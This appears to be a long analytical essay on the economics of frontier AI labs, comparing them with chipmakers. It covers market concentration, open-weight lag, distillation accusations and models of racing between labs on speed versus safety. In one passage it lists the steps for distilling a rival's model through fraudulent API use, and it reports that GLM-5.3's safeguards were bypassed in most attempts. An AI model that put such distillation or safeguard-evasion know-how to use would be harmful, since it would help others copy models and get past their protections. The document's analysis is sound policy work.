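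Governments kept some lagging chipmakers alive, and parent companies can do the same for AI labs. Google DeepMind, Qwen and Meta's lab all belong to companies with large profits from other businesses (Qwen's parent is the Chinese retailer Alibaba). Governments have played a smaller part in AI, though Zhipu AI raised money in 2025 from funds run by Chinese city governments.

The cost of this support follows from the formula. With S at $100 billion and F at $16 billion, the market has room for two labs. With three labs, each would earn $11.1 billion before fixed cost, about $5 billion short of breaking even. With four, each would be nearly $10 billion short. Four labs could stay in the market if backers covered those losses every year.

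In early 2025 tmychow doubted that even big technology companies could keep up with rising training costs. A 2028 training run might need a data centre costing $152–304 billion, and the lower figure would have used up all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. Spending since then has undercut that argument. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026, an average of $132 billion each. Companies of that size can afford $10 billion a year to keep a lab running if they think the lab matters.

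Independent labs have raised large reserves too. Anthropic's $122 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover about three years of computing at its third-quarter rate, even if it earned nothing.

Some of this money returns to its investors. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI paid it about that much or more, mostly for computing. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that such circular deals may increase concentration. They reduce a cloud company's real cost of supporting a lab, but they also tie the two together, so if the lab collapsed, its backer would lose a customer as well as an investment.

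### How many labs, and how much each one earns

With two or three labs in the market, the free-entry formula implies that each keeps 33–50% of its price after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic keeps much more, about 85% if its customers paid $16.3 billion and serving them cost $2.4 billion. In 2024, by contrast, Korinek and Vipra noted that prices at the leading labs barely covered the cost of running the models.

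Suppose labs keep a share m of their revenue regardless of how many labs there are. Each of n labs then earns mS/n before its fixed cost F, so the market can support mS/F labs. If total revenue S is $150 billion and F is $16 billion, an 85% margin supports seven labs, a 30% margin supports two, and a 10% margin doesn't support even one. The number of labs therefore depends as much on how hard they compete on price as on the cost of training.

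Many labs could survive if customers keep paying well above the cost of serving them and backers stay patient. Growing demand would help. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, while revenue rose many times over. Zhang and Zhang attribute this to customers building systems that use far more AI as it gets cheaper. It would also help if labs could stay useful without matching the leader's budget, which depends on how cheaply followers can copy (see "How long a lead lasts in AI").

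Frontier AI could end up with a few profitable labs, like TSMC's end of the chip industry, if costs outgrew the revenue of all but two or three labs and those labs' models stayed good enough for customers to pay extra. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show early signs of this. According to Nolan, its operating margin, excluding share-based pay, rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second. It fell to 11% in the third, when Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled against OpenAI. Roughly speaking, two labs now earn most of the revenue, with well-financed followers behind them, and this could last as long as the followers' backers keep paying.

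A few labs might instead end up selling a commodity, as the makers of ordinary memory chips do. Rising costs would drive most labs out, but the survivors would still have to compete on price. CNAS considers it very uncertain how much of the market "good enough" AI will take. Computing contracts that labs cannot cancel make a price war more likely, because a lab already paying for idle computers can serve another customer at almost no extra cost. Memory makers kept their factories running through gluts for the same reason. If Anthropic's usage had stayed the same, a price cut of 19% in the second quarter or 11% in the third would have wiped out its adjusted operating profit.

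## How long a lead lasts in AI

A lab can charge far more than its model costs to run only until rivals offer an equally good one, so the length of its lead depends on how quickly they can copy the model. Chips have been very hard to copy. *Chip War* describes a Soviet minister who ordered engineers to copy a Texas Instruments chip exactly, yet the Soviet industry stayed five to ten years behind despite everything it stole.

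People learned much of the skill of chipmaking by running a production line. A finished chip shows where its transistors are, but not how hot the furnace was, how pure the chemicals were, or which of several hundred steps the engineers changed when too many chips failed. By the time Soviet factories could mass-produce a copy, American factories were making newer chips.

Unlike a chip factory, a trained model can be copied as a file. DeepSeek's V3 model consists of 671 billion numbers, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with the file and enough suitable processors can run the model as well as the lab that trained it.

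### How distillation works

A follower can also get much of a model's ability without the file, by distillation. Labs do this to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the technique as widely used and legitimate. A rival that wanted to distil a model through the lab's paid service could do it like this:

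1. It collects a large number of requests that cover the skills it wants, such as finding bugs in long programs.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, with any reasoning the model shows.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the arithmetic.
4. It trains its own model on what remains. At each point in a saved answer, that model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that the stronger model chose more likely.
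5. It lets its own model attempt new tasks, has the stronger model grade the attempts, and trains on the grades.

A lab distilling its own model can train the new model to match the probabilities the original gives every possible next token. A rival usually sees only the tokens the original chose, so it learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

The answers are cheap compared with research. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the price of Claude Opus 4.6's output as $25 per million tokens. At that price, 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost a rival $800,000, and answers ten times as long would cost $8 million. Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026.

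A follower can use distillation to copy what the leader's model can already do. It won't learn from this how to build a better one, so a lab that relied on distillation would probably stay somewhat behind.

### The accusations of 2026

In February this year, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it was accusing seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another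 site's report. Some labs had allegedly passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar case that month in a joint advisory (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of those companies' model development. They said Moonshot had used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They advised American labs to share intelligence and, when they suspect distillation, to alter their models' answers subtly to make the copied data less useful.

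Some of the agencies' details cannot be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The accused labs have said little in public. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over what counts as standard industry practice, which is awkward for Anthropic because in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. American labs would also benefit commercially if governments restricted their Chinese rivals. The evidence that large-scale distillation happened is fairly strong,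 but it does not show how far behind the Chinese labs would be without distillation.

### Papers, people and stolen files

Followers also learn from published research. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) attributes DeepSeek's low costs to publicly documented methods. Its V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, stores numbers at low precision, and was trained on close to the amount of text that earlier research had found most efficient for its size. Grogan concludes that large training runs give no lasting advantage.

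The US agencies object to one of Grogan's main figures, DeepSeek's reported training cost of under $6 million, because it leaves out what the distilled data would have cost to produce. Grogan's conclusion also looks too strong commercially, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, after the paper came out.

Staff know things that no paper contains, especially about what failed. A final training run costs only about an eighth of what Anthropic spends on research computing in a year, and much of the rest goes on experiments, so someone who knows which experiments to skip can save a new employer a lot of money. California, where most of the American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

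Meta, which hired heavily for its new AI unit in 2025, caught up quickly. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Chipmakers have also lost knowledge when rivals hired their engineers. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC engineer, went to Samsung and later to SMIC, and TSMC took the matter to court. But an engineer who joins another foundry still has to get a different set of machines to work.

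Theft is the fastest way to copy a model. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's trade secrets about AI chips and data-centre software. A thief with a leading lab's weights would still need processors to run them and could hardly sell the model openly in the United States, but those obstacles might not deter a government that wanted the model for its own use.

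### The gap in months

Open-weight models give the clearest measure of how long a lead lasts, because their release dates are public and anyone can test them. The usual method is to find when a closed model reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

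Others measure different skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long the tasks take a person. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses some tests that nobody outside it has seen. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests hacking skills, as do Barry and colleagues at Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

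| Source | What it measured | Date (2026) | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | December | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | December | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | 8 months |
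| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | July | 4–5 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September | 7 months |

Part of the spread in estimates comes from how people measure the lag. In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November). Its lag was eight months measured from GPT-5 and five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro. Raschka counts from the first closed model that matched or beat the score, which tends to give the shorter lag.

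The estimated lead also depends on which tests are used. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model matched closed models that were two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, found it comparable to GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek's tests were public, and a model does better on questions that resemble its training data. CAISI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each task, on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

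All these comparisons use released models. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real lead could be longer.

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI put the gap on hacking tasks at 6–10 months in 2025, so open-weight models have gained ground there. But Epoch AI found that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can finish doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, and that closed models now handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is weak because it relies on two growth curves fitted to a short period, and the large labs are still improving their models.

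The gap also limits how long one lab can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could break into computer systems without human help, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. This gave defenders a head start of only a few months, because within five months the Chinese lab Zhipu AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, though CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and judged it very capable at hacking.

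### Falling prices and short lives

According to the OECD's index, the price of a given level of ability has been falling by about half each year. Labs also undercut their own models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $10 per million output tokens. Seven months later it released GPT-5.4 mini, which scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index (148.7 against 150.0) and cost $4.50.

Prices per token can mislead, because one model may need far more tokens than another to do the same job. CAISI compared the full cost of tasks that both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

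AI labs also replace their best models quickly. According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in 37 weeks, with four numbered versions in between, so a version lasted about seven weeks on average. Anthropic replaced its Opus models about every 12 weeks over a similar period.

| | Leading chip node | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a follower offers the same | At least 2 years | Roughly 3–8 months (open-weight models) |
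| Time until the leader replaces it | 2–3 years | 7–12 weeks |
| What a customer pays to switch | More than $1 million for masks, plus engineers' time | A change of settings, plus testing |
| Price once it is old | Can rise when old factories are scarce | Falls by about half a year |

Old models don't keep earning money the way old chip nodes do, because nothing ties a customer's product to a model for years and a better one often costs less. A lab that loses its lead therefore has much less income to fall back on than GlobalFoundries and UMC had.

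A model with a short life can still be profitable while demand is growing this fast. If Anthropic kept 85% of its third-quarter revenue after the cost of serving customers, as it seems to have done in the first half of the year, it would earn back the $2 billion spent on a training run in about two weeks. The whole research budget takes much longer to recover.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think labs will have to spend whatever they earn on the next model. They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue to stay ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980.

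### What keeps customers with the leader

Customers do not leave as soon as a rival's model is good enough, partly because the rival needs enough processors to serve them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A lab that reserved processors years ahead can keep serving customers whom an equally capable competitor lacks the capacity to serve. Open-weight models partly avoid this constraint, since any hosting company can run them. Fireworks, one such company, processes 40 trillion tokens a day, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts at twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers in March.

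Data from users could also lengthen a lead. Google stayed ahead of Microsoft in search because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will happen in most of AI, though they see coding as a possible exception. The data that improves a model for a particular business is usually stored on that business's own servers, and contracts often forbid the lab from training on it.

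Switching between AI models costs little compared with switching between chip manufacturers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo call it a configuration change and expect open-weight models to limit what labs can charge. When they wrote, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, less than a twentieth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

Sales have not followed that logic so far. Cloutier and colleagues judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, yet Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, less than 1% of OpenAI's. That figure predates Zhipu's best models, so it is better evidence of how late revenue arrives than of how much Zhipu will earn. Even so, a lab's commercial lead seems to outlast its technical one,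 perhaps because companies need time to test a new supplier, and perhaps because many will pay heavily for a model that can finish tasks 1.74 times as long.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect longer leads is that a better model may help its owner build the next one. The evaluator METR examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic evidently believes this kind of knowledge is easy to copy.

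That same month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's top executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

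METR is the more independent source, but it measured progress on well-specified tasks, where AI agents can check their own work and probably help most. Google's October finding is a self-assessment, and Kavukcuoglu's later remark is hard to reconcile with it. The two findings could also both be true, which would mean Anthropic is speeding up while a close rival is not, and a lead would grow that way.

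### What 24 months and six months are worth

Suppose being ahead earns a firm an extra $1 billion a month. A 24-month lead, about as long as a foundry used to have a new node to itself, is then worth $24 billion, and a six-month lead is worth $6 billion. Spending an extra $10 billion to gain the lead is worthwhile for the longer one but loses $4 billion on the shorter one.

A lab can still earn $24 billion over two years from six-month leads, but only by winning four in a row. If it has an even chance of winning each one, it has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four. On average, it will be ahead for half of the two years and earn $12 billion.

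Extra safety testing also uses up a larger share of a short lead. If a rival is developing its own model and will finish on a fixed date, each month of extra testing costs the leader $1 billion and takes up about 4% of a 24-month lead or 17% of a six-month one. A rival that depends on distillation can't start copying until the model is on sale, so delaying the release delays the rival too and doesn't shorten the lead. Labs therefore have more reason to fear delay when their closest competitors do their own research.

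Self-improvement could give an AI lab a lead as long as a foundry's. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and AI doubles its pace of research, while its follower continues as before. The leader then does two months' work for every month of the follower's, so the lead grows by a month each month. After 18 months the follower is 24 months behind.

The follower would probably speed up too. Suppose any lab's research doubles in speed once its models reach the leader's current level. The follower reaches that level in six months and then doubles its speed, so it stays six months behind. But each month now brings twice as much progress, so the gap in ability has doubled.

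The same is true if research keeps accelerating. If its pace doubled every six months, then after two years a leader with a six-month lead would be ahead by 96 months of work at the original pace, about as far as the Soviet chip industry lagged. The follower would still reach each level six months after the leader.

Whether that makes the lead more valuable depends on what customers pay for. If they pay a fixed premium for the best model available, six months is still worth $6 billion. If they pay in proportion to how much better the model is, the monthly premium would be 16 times as large after two years. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think a model six months newer adds little in most work, because organisations are slow to change how they operate. But a model that could do a whole research department's job might be worth far more than one that could not.

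The leader could also lengthen its lead by keeping its best models for its own research, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query. Followers would then have to rely on papers, former employees and theft.

METR's estimate supports one doubling at one company, not a doubling every six months. The public record does not yet show a longer lead. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, compared with a gap of 95 days for Kimi K3.

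## How a prize for arriving first affects speed and safety

How much a lab will risk for a six-month lead depends on how many customers the lead wins and on who suffers if haste causes a disaster. Early economic models considered only the prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled a patent race in which each firm pays a sum at the start to look for the same invention, a bigger sum makes early success more likely, and the first firm to succeed takes everything. Loury found that adding firms makes each one spend less, because each has a smaller chance of winning, but that the invention still arrives sooner. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz studied a similar contest in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980). Such races can attract too much spending, because a firm that hurries gains partly by taking the prize from a rival, and society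 gains nothing from the change of winner. The harm from hurrying in a patent race is wasted money, while models of AI races add a danger that grows with haste.

### How a close rival lowers the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

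The winning team gets 1 if its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. When a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, the probability that its AI works.
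2. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up gets (1 − e)s.
3. The runner-up holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s can be no more than Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 over a bitter rival (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. If e is 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster.

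With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), so adding teams shrinks the lead. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1. At that value, a team with no talent and no precautions ties with the most talented team taking every precaution.

| Teams | Bitter rivals (e = 1) | Milder rivals (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, turn out to be safer than teams that know everyone's. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). For two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) with μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%, against 67% when each knows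 the other's capability. Labs today are probably closer to full knowledge, since anyone can test a rival's released model, though they can hide models they haven't released.

More teams can also make the race safer, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this case gives a 2.1% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five.

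For most kinds of harm, chipmaking looks like a race with a high μ, where capability matters more than skimping on safety. Double pipes and leak tests cost little next to a factory, and skipping them would not have brought a foundry to 7 nanometres sooner. Speculative execution was different, because letting processors guess ahead without checking made them faster. Safety testing in AI is probably more like those skipped checks than like leak tests, since it takes up some of the same computers and months as development.

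Enmity in this model is the gap between winning and losing, so sharing out the prize reduces it. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled what would happen if every firm promised to give part of an enormous AI profit to good causes. If the losers value those causes as much as their own profits, promising half the prize halves the enmity. A leader with a lead of 0.3 over a bitter rival could then raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. If firms consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, safety rises only to 0.48. The promise also has to hold after the race, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to obstruct a court.

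### Racing when winning has a negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Investing in safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls "doom" but delays AGI.

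They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. A simple contest shows why this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all spending on speed. If n equal firms are racing and one spends 1% more on speed, its chance of winning rises by (1 − 1/n) percent. That increase is 0% for a firm on its own, 0.5% for one of two firms and 0.9% for one of ten, so each new competitor slightly raises the others' gain from spending more on speed.

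Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, below which each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than that, the risk of doom is so high that each firm expects a loss, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

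Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it succeeds, the winner gains 100 and the other firms gain nothing. In a catastrophe, every firm loses 60. The winner's expected payoff is 30 − 42 = −12, while a firm that stays out as a rival builds AGI can expect −42. Every firm would do better if nobody built AGI, but if a rival would otherwise build it, a firm is 30 better off building it first. In this example, the winner's expected payoff becomes negative once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 62.5%. Extra firms can push the risk past that point by drawing resources away from safety.

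*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with the mathematics investors use to time uncertain projects. It uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. When firms are few, it also lowers the risk of doom, because a firm with something to gain from a safe outcome can spend more on both safety and speed. Above a critical number of firms, it raises the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A simple cap on computing power is the opposite of this, and in a market of two or three labs it could leave them with less to spend on safety. But having few rivals and plenty of money did not make Intel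 cautious, which is a reason to be wary of relying on Dziuda's approach.

Nobody knows the critical number for real labs, since it depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much safety work reduces the danger. The model is more useful for showing that the same policy can have opposite effects in markets with two firms and with ten.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, with safety research always getting 5%. If labs put 50% into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, numbers that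 Gan takes from a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project.

Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn, and what they learn reduces the danger at every later stage. It also means spending more months with models that could already do harm. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the risk.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk month by month. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H, so a V of 1% a month means that H falls by 0.01.

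Only one lab wins the prize, and arriving earlier improves its odds. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. In Gan's main case κ is 0.075, so a one-month lead multiplies the odds by 1.08 and a one-year lead by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. If κ were zero, every lab would have the same chance of winning regardless of when it arrived, and if κ were very large, the first lab to arrive would almost certainly win.

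Suppose N identical labs are racing and one of them considers speeding up to arrive a month earlier.

1. The hurry adds V to the hazard of the lab's own path. Gan assumes that each lab's research carries one Nth of the industry's danger, so the hazard the lab itself faces rises by V/N.
2. The lab collects its reward a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
3. The lab's chance of winning rises by κ × 1/N × (1 − 1/N). As a fraction of everything the lab stands to earn, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the labs' combined value. The rest of that value goes to the labs whoever wins, provided there is no catastrophe.
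4. The lab stops speeding up when the added danger equals the gain, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, the cut in hazard that a lab needs before it will accept another month of delay. With three labs, r at 0.25% and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of this, 7.5% comes from the contest, 0.50% from the danger that each lab leaves to the others, and 0.25% from discounting.

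Under a common rule, a limit that binds every lab, all the labs arrive together and no lab's odds of winning the prize change. Together the labs also take the whole danger into account, so they accept any delay that cuts the hazard by at least r, or 0.25% a month. That threshold is about one thirty-third of the threshold for racing labs. If an extra month would lower the hazard by 5%, labs under a common rule would accept the delay and racing labs would refuse it.

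### More labs, and a more decisive contest

Gan calculates how much research labs would do in each of these cases. Research cannot exceed 95%, because safety always takes 5%.

| Case | Hurdle, a month | Computing spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, prize by lottery (κ = 0) | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
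| Three labs, κ halved | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, κ doubled | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The research shares vary much more than the dates. In the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that slows down has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by about four months. To stretch the takeoff to 69 months, labs would have to stop nearly all capability research and rely on new computers for further progress. If a common rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

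Going from three labs to two has almost the same effect as halving κ. Halving π, the prize's share of the labs' value, has the same effect as halving κ, because the hurdle depends on κ and π only through their product. Commoditization would probably lower both, because a head start would win fewer customers and leading would be less profitable, so labs would have less reason to hurry.

Gan attributes most of the racing to the contest, but the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if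 every gain from speed were three times as large.

### Why publishing everything would end the race

Labs in Gan's model could also escape the race without any rule by immediately publishing every finding about how to make models more capable. They would then share one frontier, so any lab's research would bring every lab's arrival forward by the same amount. No lab's odds of arriving first would change, and the contest would no longer affect the hurdle.

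Publication also removes the other reason to race, which a lottery for the prize would leave in place. When labs work separately, a lab gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but bears only a third of the extra danger. When three labs pool their findings, each one's research has a third as much effect on both the common date and the common danger. Because the two fractions are equal, each lab slows until V = r, just as it would under a common rule.

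Gan writes that real publication falls short of this because labs publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to eight months. At Gan's κ, a lead of that length would multiply a lab's odds by 1.25 to 1.8, so copying at today's speed weakens the contest but leaves much of it in place.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A follower can't get the findings that Gan's labs would publish from open weights or distillation, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that labs guard those findings closely.

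Gan also leaves out what research costs. A lab that had to publish at once would struggle to earn back a research budget of billions of dollars, so it might do less research and wait for others to pay for it. That would slow the race further, but might also leave no independent lab able to stay in business. The danger in Gan's model is that labs lose control of their own AI, but publishing how to build an AI that can break into computers would also help criminals, as the spread of hacking skills through GLM-5.3 suggests.

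### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan assumed that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research and chose the κ that produces this share, rather than measuring κ. The contest's 7.5% is therefore what remains after the other causes are counted. If labs do race at that speed, and if another month of delay would cut hazard by 8.3%, they must have a strong incentive to continue, but that is far from showing that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5.

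The fitted κ also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the value of a month at the racing speed falls to 1.7%, and the contest has to explain only about 1%. That implies a κ of about 0.01, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Racing labs still go much faster than labs under a common rule, whose chance of catastrophe would be 3.8%. But removing the contest now closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second.

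No value of κ fits if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. At 10%, another month of delay at the racing speed cuts hazard by 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that labs would demand even if the prize were a lottery. Impatience and the risk that falls on others would be enough to push labs past 50% research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for an AI catastrophe. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but anyone who accepts the survey figures can explain a race without much of a prize for coming first.

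Being first has had a very uneven effect in both chipmaking and AI. Chip sales give a rough check on κ, though sales of one generation are not the same as the lasting leadership in Gan's model. TSMC was six to nine months ahead of Samsung at 5 nanometres and won almost all the big orders for phone chips. If "almost all" means nine orders in ten, its odds were 9 to 1, which implies a κ of about 0.3, four times Gan's value. But TSMC also had better yields, so its lead in time was not the only reason. Samsung was first to mass-produce gate-all-around transistors but attracted hardly any customers, which would put κ near zero. In AI, OpenAI's clear technical lead in 2023 did not stop Anthropic from earning about as much by 2026.

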